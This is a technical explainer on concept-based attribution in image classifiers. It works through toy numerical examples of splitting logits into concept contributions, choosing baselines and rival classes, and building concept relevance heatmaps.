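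Suppose the dictionary contains only c1 and c2 from the three-neuron example. The greedy search picks c2 first, because it is closer in direction to w. Its coefficient is 1.4, its contribution is 1.4 × 9.8 = 13.72, and the residual contributes −0.72. Adding c1 changes the fit to

w = 0.25 c1 + 1.25 c2 + (0, 0, −1).

| | c1 | c2 | Residual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting φ | 8 | 7 | −2 | 13 |
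| Splitting w | 0.25 × 11 = 2.75 | 1.25 × 9.8 = 12.25 | −2 | 13 |

If c1 were stripes and c2 were grass, the first row would suggest that the network relied slightly more on the stripes, and the second that it relied mostly on the grass.

### Where the difference comes from

The disagreement comes from the overlap between the two concepts. Both φ and w have a part in each, so their product contains four terms besides the residual's:

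| | Part of w in c1: (0.25, 0, 0) | Part of w in c2: (0.75, 1, 0) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of φ in c1: (8, 0, 0) | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Part of φ in c2: (3, 4, 0) | 0.75 | 6.25 | 7 |
| Sum | 2.75 | 12.25 | 15 |

Splitting φ adds up the rows, and splitting w adds up the columns. The 6 in the top row comes from the picture's c1 part and the classifier's c2 part, so splitting φ counts it towards c1 and splitting w counts it towards c2.

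The dual basis gives a more general account. Each concept direction c_l has a partner d_l in the span of the concepts, which has a dot product of 1 with c_l and 0 with every other concept direction. Here the partners are d1 = (1, −0.75, 0) and d2 = (0, 1.25, 0). A dot product with the partner gives the amount of a concept without any admixture from the others. For instance, d1·φ = 11 − 3 = 8, where c1·φ was 11. The two contributions are then

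- splitting φ: (d_l·φ) × (c_l·w)
- splitting w: (c_l·φ) × (d_l·w).

The formulas differ only in whether the partner multiplies the features or the weights. If the concepts are at right angles and have length 1, each direction is its own partner, so the formulas agree. They also agree for orthogonal subspaces of any dimension. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) uses only orthogonal concepts. Its formula projects both the activations and the model's response to them onto the concept before multiplying. At the last layer the response is w, so every entry off the diagonal of a table like the one above would be zero.

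For oblique concepts, even the sign of a concept's contribution can depend on the method. Suppose another class has the weights (1, 2, −1), which give the original picture a logit of 17 before the bias. Splitting φ gives c1 a contribution of 8. Splitting w gives c1 a coefficient of −0.5 and a contribution of −5.5. Interpretable Basis Decomposition doesn't allow negative coefficients, so it would leave c1 out of the explanation.

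### Patterns and detectors

The better split depends on what the concept vectors stand for. Suppose the network built φ by adding 8 units of c1 and 5 units of c2, and a slightly different picture has one more unit of c1. The logit rises by 1. Splitting φ assigns the whole increase to c1, while splitting w assigns 0.25 to c1 and 0.75 to c2, although the amount of c2 hasn't changed. Splitting φ is therefore better for explaining a single picture with vectors that describe what a concept adds to the features. Splitting w has the corresponding advantage when the classifier changes and the picture stays the same. If training added one unit of c1 to w, the logit would rise by 11, and splitting w would assign all of it to c1.

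But Zhou and colleagues' vectors come from classifiers, which makes them detectors. A good wheel detector has to ignore whatever else tends to appear near wheels, so its direction may differ from the pattern that a wheel adds to the features. An ideal detector for c1 would be its partner d1. If the dictionary contained d1 and d2 instead of c1 and c2, splitting w would give

w = 1 d1 + 1.4 d2 + (0, 0, −1),

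with contributions of 1 × 8 = 8 and 1.4 × 5 = 7, the same as splitting φ. The two methods thus conflict when they receive the same vectors, and agree when one receives patterns and the other the matching detectors. In practice, the match is unlikely to be exact. Zhou and colleagues train each detector separately, without requiring it to give zero for the patterns of the other concepts.

In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) learn an encoding direction and a decoding direction for each concept. The encoding direction describes how the network represents the concept in the features, and the decoding direction is used to measure how much of the concept is present. A concept's contribution is this amount, relative to a baseline, multiplied by the dot product of w with the encoding direction. This has the same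 form as splitting φ. During training, a penalty pushes each decoding direction towards being orthogonal to the encoding directions of the other concepts, which is the main condition that defines a dual basis.

In a test on artificial data with known true directions, each feature vector had eight dimensions and mixed three concepts with two irrelevant patterns. The method recovered the encoding directions almost perfectly with the penalty, and less well without it. The amounts it read out, which ranged from 0 to 5, were off by about 0.06. This shows that the approach works when the features are sums of fixed directions, but not whether a trained image classifier's features have that form.

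On a real network, the pairs matched less well. Doumanoglou and colleagues explain ResNet18's correct labelling of a picture as a baseball field, with a logit of 19.7. The main positive contributions came from concepts labelled "batter's box" and "baseball stadium", and from the absence of "train" and "forest road". Because the learned directions don't satisfy the conditions exactly, each contribution needs a correction term. The correction reversed the sign of the contribution for several concepts, including ones labelled "sky", "highway" and "train". Doumanoglou and colleagues acknowledge that this affects the quality of the explanation, but add that many of these concepts, including "train", differed only marginally from the baseline before the correction, which may partly account for the reversals.

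### What happens when a concept is missing

The contribution of an oblique concept depends on which other concepts are in the set. If a search found c1 but missed c2, the feature vector would split into (11, 0, 0) and a residual of (0, 4, 2). c1 would then contribute 11 instead of 8, and the residual would contribute 2 instead of −2. The total would still be 13.

The residual has to be at right angles to every concept in the set. The picture contains 5 units of c2, which have a component of (3, 0, 0) along c1. That component is counted towards c1, and only (0, 4, 0) goes to the residual. A concept's contribution can therefore include part of the contribution of an undiscovered concept that resembles it. For example, if "wheel" is in the set and "tyre" is not, "wheel" will probably be credited with part of what the tyres contributed.

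Splitting w is more sensitive to the choice of concepts in this example. With c1 as the only concept, both methods give it a contribution of 11, because a single concept has nothing to overlap with. Adding c2 reduces the contribution of c1 to 2.75 when w is split, and to 8 in the other method. If the two directions were at right angles, adding or removing one concept would not change the other's contribution.

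Removing a concept from a picture is ambiguous in the same way. Subtracting the part (8, 0, 0) leaves (3, 4, 2) and lowers the logit by 8. Erasing everything that points along c1, including the component that came from c2, leaves (0, 4, 2) and lowers the logit by 11.

### Standard attribution methods at the last layer

Once the parts are fixed, insertion, occlusion and gradient-times-input all give r^l, as they agreed in the toy case with two neurons. Two other popular methods, integrated gradients and Shapley values, also give r^l.

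Integrated gradients is the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in 2017. It moves the input in a straight line from a baseline to its actual value, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the change in the input. For a concept with amount u_l and a baseline of zero, the attribution is

u_l × ∫₀¹ (gradient with respect to u_l, evaluated at αu) dα,

where u is the list of all the amounts and α runs from 0 to 1. The logit is linear in the amounts, so the gradient is c_l·w at every point of the line. Its average is also c_l·w, and the attribution is u_l × (c_l·w) = r^l.

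The appendix to Fel and colleagues' paper gives half this value. Their derivation differentiates the score at αu with respect to u, which introduces an extra factor of α, and the integral of α from 0 to 1 is one half. The definition uses the gradient at αu, without that factor. Integrated gradients must add up to the difference between the score at the input and at the baseline, which is 13 in the example, but the halved values add up to 6.5. The error doesn't affect any ranking of concepts, so the optimality results that Fel and colleagues build on it still hold.

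Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here, the method adds the parts to an empty feature vector one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each part changes the logit. The three parts of the example have six possible orders. A linear layer has no interactions between its inputs, so c1 raises the logit by 8 in every order, and its average is 8. In a network with interactions, the order would matter, and dividing up the interactions is the difficult part of computing Shapley values.

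Other methods do not reduce to r^l, even at the last layer. The table treats the residual as a third concept with direction (0, 0, 1) and sets the bias to zero. Most of the formulas are based on the appendix of Fel and colleagues, and the Sobol index formula follows from the index's definition.

| Method | Result for part l | c1 | c2 | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input, integrated gradients from zero, occlusion to zero, Shapley values | r^l | 8 | 7 | −2 |
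| RISE: average score with part l intact and the others randomly weakened | b + ½(φ·w + r^l) | 10.5 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Saliency: the gradient alone | c_l·w | 1 | 1.4 | −1 |
| SmoothGrad: average gradient over noisy copies | c_l·w | 1 | 1.4 | −1 |
| VarGrad: variance of the gradient over noisy copies | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sobol index: share of the score's variance under random weakening | (r^l)² / sum of all squares | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.03 |

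RISE keeps the order of the contributions, but its values don't add up to the logit. Saliency and SmoothGrad give ICE's concept weight, which doesn't depend on how much of the concept the picture contains, and in this example they rank c2 first. VarGrad is useless at this layer because the gradient is constant. The Sobol index has no sign, so a concept that lowers the logit by 7 would look the same as one that raises it by 7.

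Kůr and colleagues tested how far such agreement depends on linearity, using a ResNet-50 and 25,000 images. With four concept-finding methods that reconstruct the features linearly, the contributions matched the reconstructed logit to within 0.00002. With 50 concepts from an autoencoder with a non-linear decoder, the typical gap was 0.09 for gradient-times-input, 2.4 for insertion and 4.5 for occlusion, even though the classifier's final layer was still linear.

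All four methods take the parts as given, so their agreement on 8 doesn't confirm that c1 really contributed that amount. If the only parts were c1 and the residual (0, 4, 2), all four would give c1 a contribution of exactly 11.

### How much additivity leaves open

Additivity fixes the sum of the contributions. If the residual is at right angles to the concepts, the span of the concepts also determines how much of the sum comes from the concepts together and how much from the residual. In the example, any two independent directions in the plane of the first two neurons together contribute 15, and the residual contributes −2, whichever vector is split. These conditions don't determine how the 15 is divided between the two directions. In the next table, c1 stays fixed and only the angle between it and the second direction changes.

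| Angle | Splitting φ: c1 | Splitting φ: second concept | Splitting w: c1 | Splitting w: second concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 11 | 4 | 11 | 4 |
| 53° (the running example) | 8 | 7 | 2.75 | 12.25 |
| 20° | 0.0 | 15.0 | −19.2 | 34.2 |
| 10° | −11.7 | 26.7 | −51.4 | 66.4 |

The picture, the network and the first concept are the same in every row, and every row is exactly additive. At small angles, the amounts are unstable, so the contributions become large and nearly cancel. A pair of large contributions with opposite signs is therefore a reason to check whether two concepts are almost parallel.

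Orthogonal concepts avoid this instability, but someone still has to choose the directions. Chormai and colleagues propose choosing the subspace with the largest average contribution, so that the explanation concentrates on what affects the output. They use this method at intermediate layers, and a related method of theirs separated the evidence for "basketball" in one picture into the court, the outfits, the faces and the ball. For a single picture at the last layer, the single direction that contributes most is halfway between φ and w. In the example, it contributes 16.8 to a total of 13, and the directions orthogonal to it together contribute −3.8. A direction chosen this way is expected to contribute a lot, whether or not it corresponds to anything in the picture.

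## What a contribution is measured against

A concept's contribution depends on the score being split and the starting point used for comparison, as well as on the choice of concepts. In the running example, c1 contributes 8 to the logit of one class, compared with a feature vector of zeros. Other scores and starting points also give additive contributions, and with some of them c1 contributes 0.

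### The same vector added to every class

Adding the same vector s to every class's weight vector changes every logit by the same amount, φ·s. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so they stay the same for every picture.

With s = (0, −2, 0), the class weights in the running example change from (1, 1, −1) to (1, −1, −1).

| Weights | c1 | c2 | Residual | Logit before the bias |
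|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 7 | −2 | 13 |
| Shifted | 8 | −1 | −2 | 5 |

c2 is strong evidence for the class in the first row and weak evidence against it in the second, yet nobody could tell the two networks apart by their predictions. A suitable s could give c1 and c2 any contributions at all.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) make the point more generally in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Adding the same function of the picture to every logit, however complicated the function, doesn't change the loss. They conclude that single logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

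Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, modified VGG19, a standard image classifier. They summed the activations at the top left position of its last grid, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. The predictions stayed the same. They then tested Grad-CAM, a method that makes heatmaps from the gradient of a score. When they applied it to the logits, the heatmaps highlighted the top left corner even if the object was elsewhere. The heatmaps did not change when they applied it to the probabilities. Further training would not remove the extra term, because the loss doesn't depend on it.

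### What training does to the shift

Lerma and Lucas added their shift by hand. In ordinary training, the shared part of the class weights is usually small, and Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) help explain why in *Neural Mechanics*. Adding the same number to a neuron's weights for all the classes leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradients for those weights sum to zero. Gradient descent therefore raises some of the weights and lowers others by the same total, and their sum keeps its random starting value. In *Transformative or Conservative?*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) prove that, in the limit of very small steps, these sums are essentially the only quantities that a softmax layer conserves.

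Many training recipes also include weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. The gradients cannot restore the sums over classes, so weight decay shrinks them towards zero. Even without it, the average over a thousand classes is normally small because random starting values mostly cancel.

The raw logit of such a network is therefore close to a comparison with the average class. If the running example had only one other class, with weights (1, 0, 0), the average weights would be (1, 0.5, −0.5). Subtracting these from the original class's weights would leave (0, 0.5, −0.5), and the contributions of c1, c2 and the residual would become 0, 2 and −1.

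This argument does not cover Adam, a popular optimiser, because Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately, which can make the sums drift. Readers can easily check a particular network by averaging its class weight vectors. Subtracting that average from every class's vector gives a standard version of the weights with the same predictions.

### Comparing with a rival class

People often want a narrower comparison than the average class. Someone who asks why a network chose "beagle" probably wants to know why it did not choose another dog, but the average over ImageNet includes trucks and teapots. An alternative is to split the margin, which is the chosen class's logit minus a rival's. If the rival has the weight vector v, concept l contributes φ^l·(w − v) to the margin, and any vector added to every class's weight vector cancels.

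With the same rival as before, and equal biases, the split is:

| | c1 | c2 | Residual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen class | 8 | 7 | −2 | 13 |
| Rival | 8 | 3 | 0 | 11 |
| Difference | 0 | 4 | −2 | 2 |

c1 has the largest raw contribution, but it raises both logits equally and plays no part in the choice.

With more than two classes, the contributions depend on which rival class the chosen class is compared with. Suppose a third class has the weights (0, 1, 1) and a logit of 6. Against that class, the contributions to the margin are 8, 3 and −4, so c1 is now the most important concept. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, compare three ways of handling several rivals: using only the strongest, taking the mean of all of them, or weighting each by its share of the probability not assigned to the chosen class.

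| Comparison | c1 | c2 | Residual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest rival | 0 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Mean of the rivals | 4 | 3.5 | −3 | 4.5 |
| Weighted rivals | 0.05 | 3.99 | −2.01 | 2.03 |

For most gradient-based methods, explaining the probability of the chosen class is the same as explaining the weighted contrast, up to a scaling factor. If p is the probability of the chosen class and p_s that of rival s, the derivative of p is p(1 − p) with respect to the chosen class's logit and −p·p_s with respect to the rival's. Dividing both by p(1 − p) gives 1 and −p_s/(1 − p), which are the weights of the contrast.

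Eriksson and colleagues tested heatmaps rather than concepts, in a reproduction of a 2022 study by Wang and Wang. For nine ImageNet classifiers, they changed image pixels slightly in the direction each explanation indicated. Following explanations of the raw logit or the mean contrast mainly raised the logit, while following those of the strongest-rival or weighted contrast raised the probability and the accuracy. The mean contrast behaved almost exactly like the raw logit. This is expected if the weight vectors of the n classes sum to nearly zero, because subtracting the mean of the rivals' vectors from a class's vector w then only multiplies w by about n/(n − 1).

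They also used pictures that a VGG-16 network did not clearly assign to one bird species. On average, the second most likely species had 29% of the combined probability of the top two. The researchers then blurred everything except the regions that a Grad-CAM heatmap marked as positive for the second species. That species' share rose to 46% with heatmaps for the raw logit and to 76% with heatmaps for the weighted contrast. Keeping only the negative regions should have lowered the share. It fell to 20% with the contrast, but rose to 40% with the raw logit. The test measures probabilities, which favours a method that explains them. It is good evidence that raw-logit heatmaps can mislead about the decision, but not that they misdescribe the logit.

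### Contrastive concept importance

*Contrastive Concept Importance* applies the comparison with a rival to concepts. It uses non-negative matrix factorisation to find ten concepts in a ResNet50's penultimate-layer activations for pictures of the target class. It then applies integrated gradients to the margin, from a baseline where every concept's amount is zero. With a linear final layer, a concept's score is its amount times the dot product of its direction with w − v.

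Each score is also the sum of P, the concept's contribution to the target's logit, and Q, its contribution to the rival's logit with the sign reversed. In the running example, c1 has P = 8 and Q = −8, while c2 has P = 7 and Q = −3. A concept that supports both classes equally scores 0, as does one that affects neither, but P and Q are nonzero only for the first.

The main example compares beagles with English foxhounds, which the network often confuses. One of the beagle concepts had a strongly negative score, so it favoured the foxhound. Another was important for "beagle" in general but mattered much less for this pair. Several concepts had a large P and a large negative Q that partly cancelled it, which suggests that they stood for "hound" or "dog". More concepts clearly favoured the beagle when the rival was the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with beagles less often.

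The researchers checked the rankings by removing the top two concepts in 202 pairs of classes. This moved the margin in the predicted direction more than removing two random concepts did. The advantage over a ranking by ordinary importance was clearest for the concepts that favoured the rival.

A further experiment paired each of 12 target classes with increasingly distant rivals. For every pair, it measured how much removing the top two concepts changed the margin and the score of a wider group, such as dogs, against all other classes. For beagle and foxhound, the removal also considerably affected the evidence for "dog". The effect tended to be more specific to the pair when the rival was more distant. So for the closest pairs, where a contrast would be most useful, ten concepts may be too coarse to isolate what separates the classes.

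The factorisation also loses part of the features, so the paper advises caution about the absolute size of the scores. The concepts come only from pictures of the target class, so if foxhounds have a feature that beagles lack, the beagle concepts may not include it. Swapping target and rival could then give a different explanation of the same margin.

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* uses "contrastive" differently. In that paper, a contrastive explanation is a smallest set of concepts whose erasure changes the prediction to any other class. An abductive explanation is a smallest set that keeps the prediction when all other concepts are erased. If the running example has only the first rival, c2 alone is both kinds of explanation. Subtracting its part leaves (8, 0, 2), which gives the class a logit of 6 and the rival 8, so the prediction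 changes. Subtracting c1 instead leaves the margin at 2, so the prediction stays the same. Such sets show which concepts the decision needs, but not how much each one contributes.

### The case for the raw logit

The raw logit is simpler, and the stored parameters determine it. Two people with the same network and the same concepts will get the same contributions, whereas a contrast also requires them to agree on a rival class. The weighted contrast chooses automatically, but its weights change from picture to picture, so contributions are harder to compare. Some classifiers give each class a separate yes-or-no probability instead of using softmax. For these, adding the same amount to every logit would change the predictions, so the objection to the raw logit does not apply.

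Srinivas and Fleuret suggest why raw logits might be informative even with softmax. The logits can be read as describing, up to a constant, how likely a picture is to occur together with a class, as well as how likely the class is given the picture. They hypothesize that the gradients of logits look sensible because ordinary training happens to make this implicit description fairly accurate. In their experiments, the gradients became more structured and more useful as explanations when training improved the description, and less so when training worsened it. If they are right, a raw contribution may partly reflect what is typical of the class, including features it shares with its rivals.

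A raw contribution measures how much a concept added to a class's score, while a contribution to the margin measures how much the concept favoured that class over a particular alternative. For a misclassified picture, people usually want the contribution to the margin, and the correct class is the obvious alternative. But comparing with only one alternative can hide a shortcut. If grass raises the scores of all dog breeds equally, it contributes nothing to the margin between any two breeds, even if the network would not have recognised a dog without it.

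### Zero features as a starting point

All the contributions so far, including those to the margin, start from a feature vector of zeros. With a different baseline φ₀, the contribution of concept l is (φ^l − φ₀^l)·w, and the constant grows from b to b + φ₀·w. If (8, 0, 0) is a typical feature vector for the network, the running example becomes:

| Baseline | Constant | c1 | c2 | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
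| (0, 0, 0) | b | 8 | 7 | −2 |
| (8, 0, 0) | b + 8 | 0 | 7 | −2 |

Both rows add up to b + 13. The second row shows that this picture has no more of c1 than usual, so c1 cannot explain why its score differs from a typical one.

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) shows the same problem at the input. It compares two networks for handwritten digits that have the same weights and give the same outputs, but one takes pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other takes values from −1 to 0. Gradient-times-input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline give the two networks different attributions, because zero means black in one encoding and white in the other. Integrated gradients gives matching attributions when the baseline is a black image in both.

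After a ReLU, zero means that no neuron is active. But a real picture probably never produces a pooled feature vector of zeros, and what the network would do with one may be of little interest. Some networks, such as EfficientNet, allow negative activations, so zero is not their lowest value. With a zero baseline, a concept with an amount of zero always contributes nothing, so its absence can never count as evidence. With the baseline (8, 0, 0) instead, c1 would contribute −5 for a picture with only 3 units of it.

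### Writing, reading and an undecided baseline

Doumanoglou and colleagues (2025) use a baseline at which the network is undecided. They model the features at each grid position as a weighted sum of encoding directions, which represent concepts, plus some irrelevant patterns and a vector that is the same everywhere. They then use decoding directions to read how much of each concept is present. The constant vector adds an unknown offset to every reading, so only differences between readings are meaningful, and the method has to choose a reference point.

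One experiment shows why it matters to distinguish the encoding direction from the decoding direction. The researchers trained a small network to recognise bishops, knights and rooks, and added the word "rook" as a watermark to half of the rook pictures. When every test picture had the watermark, the network classified them all as rooks, with 34% accuracy. Subtracting the watermark's encoding direction wherever its detector found the watermark raised the accuracy to 65% without retraining. Subtracting the decoding direction instead gave no improvement.

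On two larger networks, they altered pictures to increase a concept's reading and recorded how the features moved. For about 90% of the concepts they tested, the cosine similarity between this movement and the encoding direction was above 0.7 (1 would be perfect agreement), so the pairs match fairly well but not exactly.

The method constructs a baseline for each picture by moving its features along the encoding directions until every concept detector is on the border between "present" and "absent", then setting negative activations to zero. While learning the directions, it also pushes the network's predictions at these baselines to be as uncertain as possible. The method explains the picture's logit minus the baseline's logit, so the bias cancels.

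For the baseball field picture, the logits were 19.7 and 0.0003. Concepts, including the correction terms, accounted for all but 0.28 of the difference. The method leaves little room for a residual because it used 512 concepts in a 512-dimensional space. The baseline also allows a concept's absence to contribute. "Train" lowers the logit for "baseball field", so having less of it than the undecided baseline raises the score.

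A baseline at which the network is completely undecided doesn't remove the dependence on a shared shift, because adding s to all the class weights changes the difference that the method explains by s·(φ − φ₀). Splitting the margin between two classes from such a baseline would cancel the shift. It would also leave no constant, because all the logits are equal at the baseline and the margin there is zero. The baseline would still be artificial and different for each picture, so the same contribution in two pictures may be measured from different starting points.

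## Heatmaps that show where a concept contributes

The pooled feature vector is an average over grid positions, so a concept's contribution to a logit is also an average, with one term for each position. A heatmap of these terms shows where on the grid the contribution comes from. The sums are exact here too, but it is harder to tell which pixels a grid position represents.

### The class activation map

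For a grid of width W and height H, with a feature vector φ_xy at each position, the logit before the bias is

φ·w = (1/WH) (Σ φ_xy)·w = (1/WH) Σ (φ_xy·w).

The dot product is linear, so it can move inside the sum. The numbers φ_xy·w form the class activation map that Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2015. The bias doesn't belong to any position, and they set it to zero because it hardly affected accuracy.

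They also tested whether the maps find objects, by drawing a box around the largest connected region where a map exceeded 20% of its maximum. For 43% of validation pictures, their GoogLeNet variant, which has a 14 × 14 grid, had no correct combination of class and box among its top five guesses. The original GoogLeNet classified better, but this error was 49%, which they attribute to its coarser 7 × 7 grid. With a refined way of choosing boxes, the variant's error on the test set was 37.1%, close to the 34.2% of an AlexNet trained on annotated boxes. The maps therefore contain information about where objects are, but a box that fits an object doesn't show that the network relied on the whole object.

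### Splitting the map by concept

The feature vector at each position splits into concept parts in the same way as the pooled one. Vielhaben and colleagues define the concept relevance heatmap of concept l as

r^l_xy = φ^l_xy·w.

Suppose that the feature vector of the running example, (11, 4, 2), is the average of four vectors on a 2 × 2 grid.

| Position | Feature vector | c1 | c2 | Residual | Class map |
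|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | (20, 0, 0) | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Top right | (15, 4, 0) | 12 | 7 | 0 | 19 |
| Bottom left | (9, 12, 1) | 0 | 21 | −1 | 20 |
| Bottom right | (0, 0, 7) | 0 | 0 | −7 | −7 |
| Average | (11, 4, 2) | 8 | 7 | −2 | 13 |

In every row, the concept and residual values add up to the class map value. Each column averages to the contribution calculated earlier from the pooled vector. Three positions look almost equally important on the class map, but the concept maps show that the evidence came from c1 at the top left, c2 at the bottom left and a mixture at the top right.

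Vielhaben and colleagues write the class map with a factor of 1/WH and the concept maps without it. By these definitions, the class map above would be 5 at the top left, where the concept maps add up to 20. On a 14 × 14 grid, the two scales differ by a factor of 196. Either scale works if all the maps use it. Without the factor, the average of a map equals its share of the logit. With the factor, the sum of the map equals that share. Zhou and colleagues need no factor because they define pooling as a sum.

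The columns average correctly because the split is linear. Fits from non-negative matrix factorisation don't always average correctly. Suppose a picture has only two positions, with the vectors (2, 4, 2) and (20, 4, 2), which also average to (11, 4, 2). The best non-negative amounts of c1 and c2 are 0 and 4.4 at the first position, and 17 and 5 at the second. These average to 8.5 and 4.7, but fitting the pooled vector directly gives 8 and 5. For concepts fitted this way, the heatmap agrees with the contribution only if the contribution is the average of the fits at each position.

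A concept's location on the heatmap can also depend on whether the method splits the features or the weights. Interpretable Basis Decomposition, which splits the weights, makes its heatmaps from the readings q_c·φ_xy, and Zhou and colleagues derive them from pooling in the same way. In the table, the top left position contains only c1. Splitting w still assigns 5 of that position's 20 points to c1 and 15 to c2, because c2 overlaps with c1 and has the larger coefficient. The heatmap would therefore show c2 as important in a place where, according to splitting the features, it is absent.

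### Enlarging the map

Software usually enlarges a 7 × 7 map to the size of the picture by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest grid values. The weights depend on the pixel's position but not on the values, so adding the concept maps before or after enlarging gives the same result. As Vielhaben and colleagues note, the enlarged concept and residual maps therefore still add up to the enlarged class map at each pixel.

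Enlarging a heatmap from the grid to the full image changes its total. If each grid position becomes a block of 32 × 32 pixels, the sum grows about 1,024 times. The average can also change, depending on how the software aligns the grid with the image. One convention places each grid value at the centre of its block and repeats the outer values up to the border, which preserves the average when the grid is enlarged by a whole-number factor. Another places the outermost grid values exactly on the border pixels, which gives those values less weight. When a row of three values is enlarged to five this way, (12, 0, 0) becomes (12, 6, 0, 0, 0) and its average falls from 4 to 3.6, while (0, 12, 0) becomes (0, 6, 12, 6, 0) and its average rises from 4 to 4.8. It is therefore safer to calculate contributions on the grid and use the enlarged map only for display.

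Some other display choices destroy additivity altogether. One is to hide negative values, which would remove the whole residual from the example. Another is to scale each concept's map separately, as Akash and colleagues do with a range of 0 to 1. A concept that adds 0.1 to the logit can then look as bright as one that adds 8, so viewers can compare brightness within a map but not between maps.

### Presence and contribution

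Vielhaben and colleagues pair each relevance heatmap with a concept activation map, which shows how strongly the concept is present at each position, whatever its effect on the class. Each value is the length of φ^l_xy divided by the length of the longest feature vector in the picture, which is 20 in the example.

| Position | c1 | c2 | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Top right | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0 |
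| Bottom left | 0 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |

Activation maps help people identify what a concept represents. For each concept, Vielhaben and colleagues rank test pictures by the highest value in the activation map and show the top few as prototypes. In the police van example, two of the five concepts looked like livery, one of them together with windows. The relevance heatmaps show that these two contributed most. Another concept raised the logit although its prototypes suggested buildings, which are not part of a van. The residual was slightly active but lowered the logit, like the bottom right position in the 2 × 2 example. An activation map alone would show that the background was present, but not that it counted against the class.

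For a concept with a single direction, a relevance heatmap adds little to a map of the concept's amount. The contribution at each position is the amount there multiplied by the same number, c_l·w, so the two maps differ only by a constant factor, which may be negative. For a concept with a subspace, the maps can differ in more than scale, because the parts of two activations that lie in the subspace can have the same length but point in different directions. One kind of livery might therefore raise the logit while another lowers it.

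Vielhaben and colleagues found a mean correlation of 0.45 between the activation maps and the positive parts of the relevance heatmaps across the test pictures for their ten classes. They treat this as a sanity check. But some correlation was likely, because both maps come from the same vectors and a contribution cannot be large where the concept's part is very short. At a correlation of 0.45, one map accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other, so an activation map is a poor substitute for a relevance heatmap.

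Other methods make a similar distinction. *Why Fake?* (2026), which explains fake-image detectors, uses a yes-or-no map for a concept's presence and a separate map for its contribution. It measures contributions relative to the undecided baseline described in the previous section. *ConEx* (2026) multiplies a presence map by a map of relevance to the class. The product highlights places where both are high, but the concepts' maps need not add up to the class map. If two concepts share a position and only one supports the class, multiplication can also credit the other. *ConEx* weights the relevance separately for each concept, which may reduce this problem.

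### How much of the picture a position covers

A bright spot on the enlarged map seems to mark the pixels that mattered. But the feature vector at a grid position depends on a much larger area, called its receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a rule for calculating its width by working backwards from the last layer:

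width before a layer = stride × width after it + (kernel size − stride).

A layer's kernel size is the width of the patch it reads at once, and its stride is how far it moves between patches. Starting from one position, three layers with a kernel size of 3 and a stride of 2 give widths of 3, 7 and 15.

Real networks have many more layers. The table on the GitHub page *receptive field*, which accompanies the same work, lists a version of ResNet-50 with a receptive field 483 pixels wide and a total stride of 32. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels would produce a 7 × 7 grid, and every position in the grid could depend on every pixel.

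Influence varies across the receptive field, however. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li et al., 2017) points out that central pixels can reach the output by many more paths than pixels at the edge. For example, with four one-dimensional convolutional layers of kernel size 2, five input pixels can affect one output, and they reach it by 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 paths respectively. With more layers, this pattern approaches a bell curve whose width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the full receptive field grows linearly.

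They measured the effect in a ResNet for labelling street scenes, using the gradient of one central output with respect to the pixels. The full receptive field was 505 pixels wide, but the area with a noticeable influence was about 100 pixels wide before training and 150 after. Grid positions in this network were 16 pixels apart, so after training this area was more than nine positions wide. A position therefore tends to represent its own part of the picture along with some of its surroundings. If "wheel" is bright at one position, the network may have recognised the wheel partly from the car around it.

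The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the step from grid to pixels "a huge leap of trust", though it considers a rough correspondence between the two reasonable for convolutional networks. Tracing a concept's contribution back through the earlier layers requires another attribution method, which has its own assumptions.

Grad-CAM has a further problem in networks with several layers after the grid. It gives each neuron one weight for the whole grid, the average of its gradients, even if the later layers depend on some positions and not others. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a version of VGG16 that could not use the bottom nine rows of its 14 × 14 grid, so the bottom 54 pixel rows of a picture, 24% of its area, could not affect the prediction. The network still reached a top-5 accuracy of 87%, but Grad-CAM and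 most related methods highlighted objects in that part of the picture. This cannot happen with average pooling and a linear head, because every position has the same weights. Interpretable Basis Decomposition uses the averaged gradient for AlexNet and VGG16, so its heatmaps for those networks may have the same fault.

### Position in transformers

The heatmap formulas stay the same if a transformer averages its patch tokens before a linear layer. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) shows this for class activation maps with a Swin transformer. Vielhaben and colleagues made concept activation maps for another Swin model and enlarged them only to 14 × 14 to reflect the patch size.

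A heatmap locates a concept less reliably in a transformer than in a convolutional network, because attention lets tokens exchange information over long distances. Vielhaben and colleagues argue that training still tends to produce localised features. *SAP-ViT* (2026) warns that a token in the last layer may hold information from several regions, so an influential token doesn't necessarily show which region was responsible.

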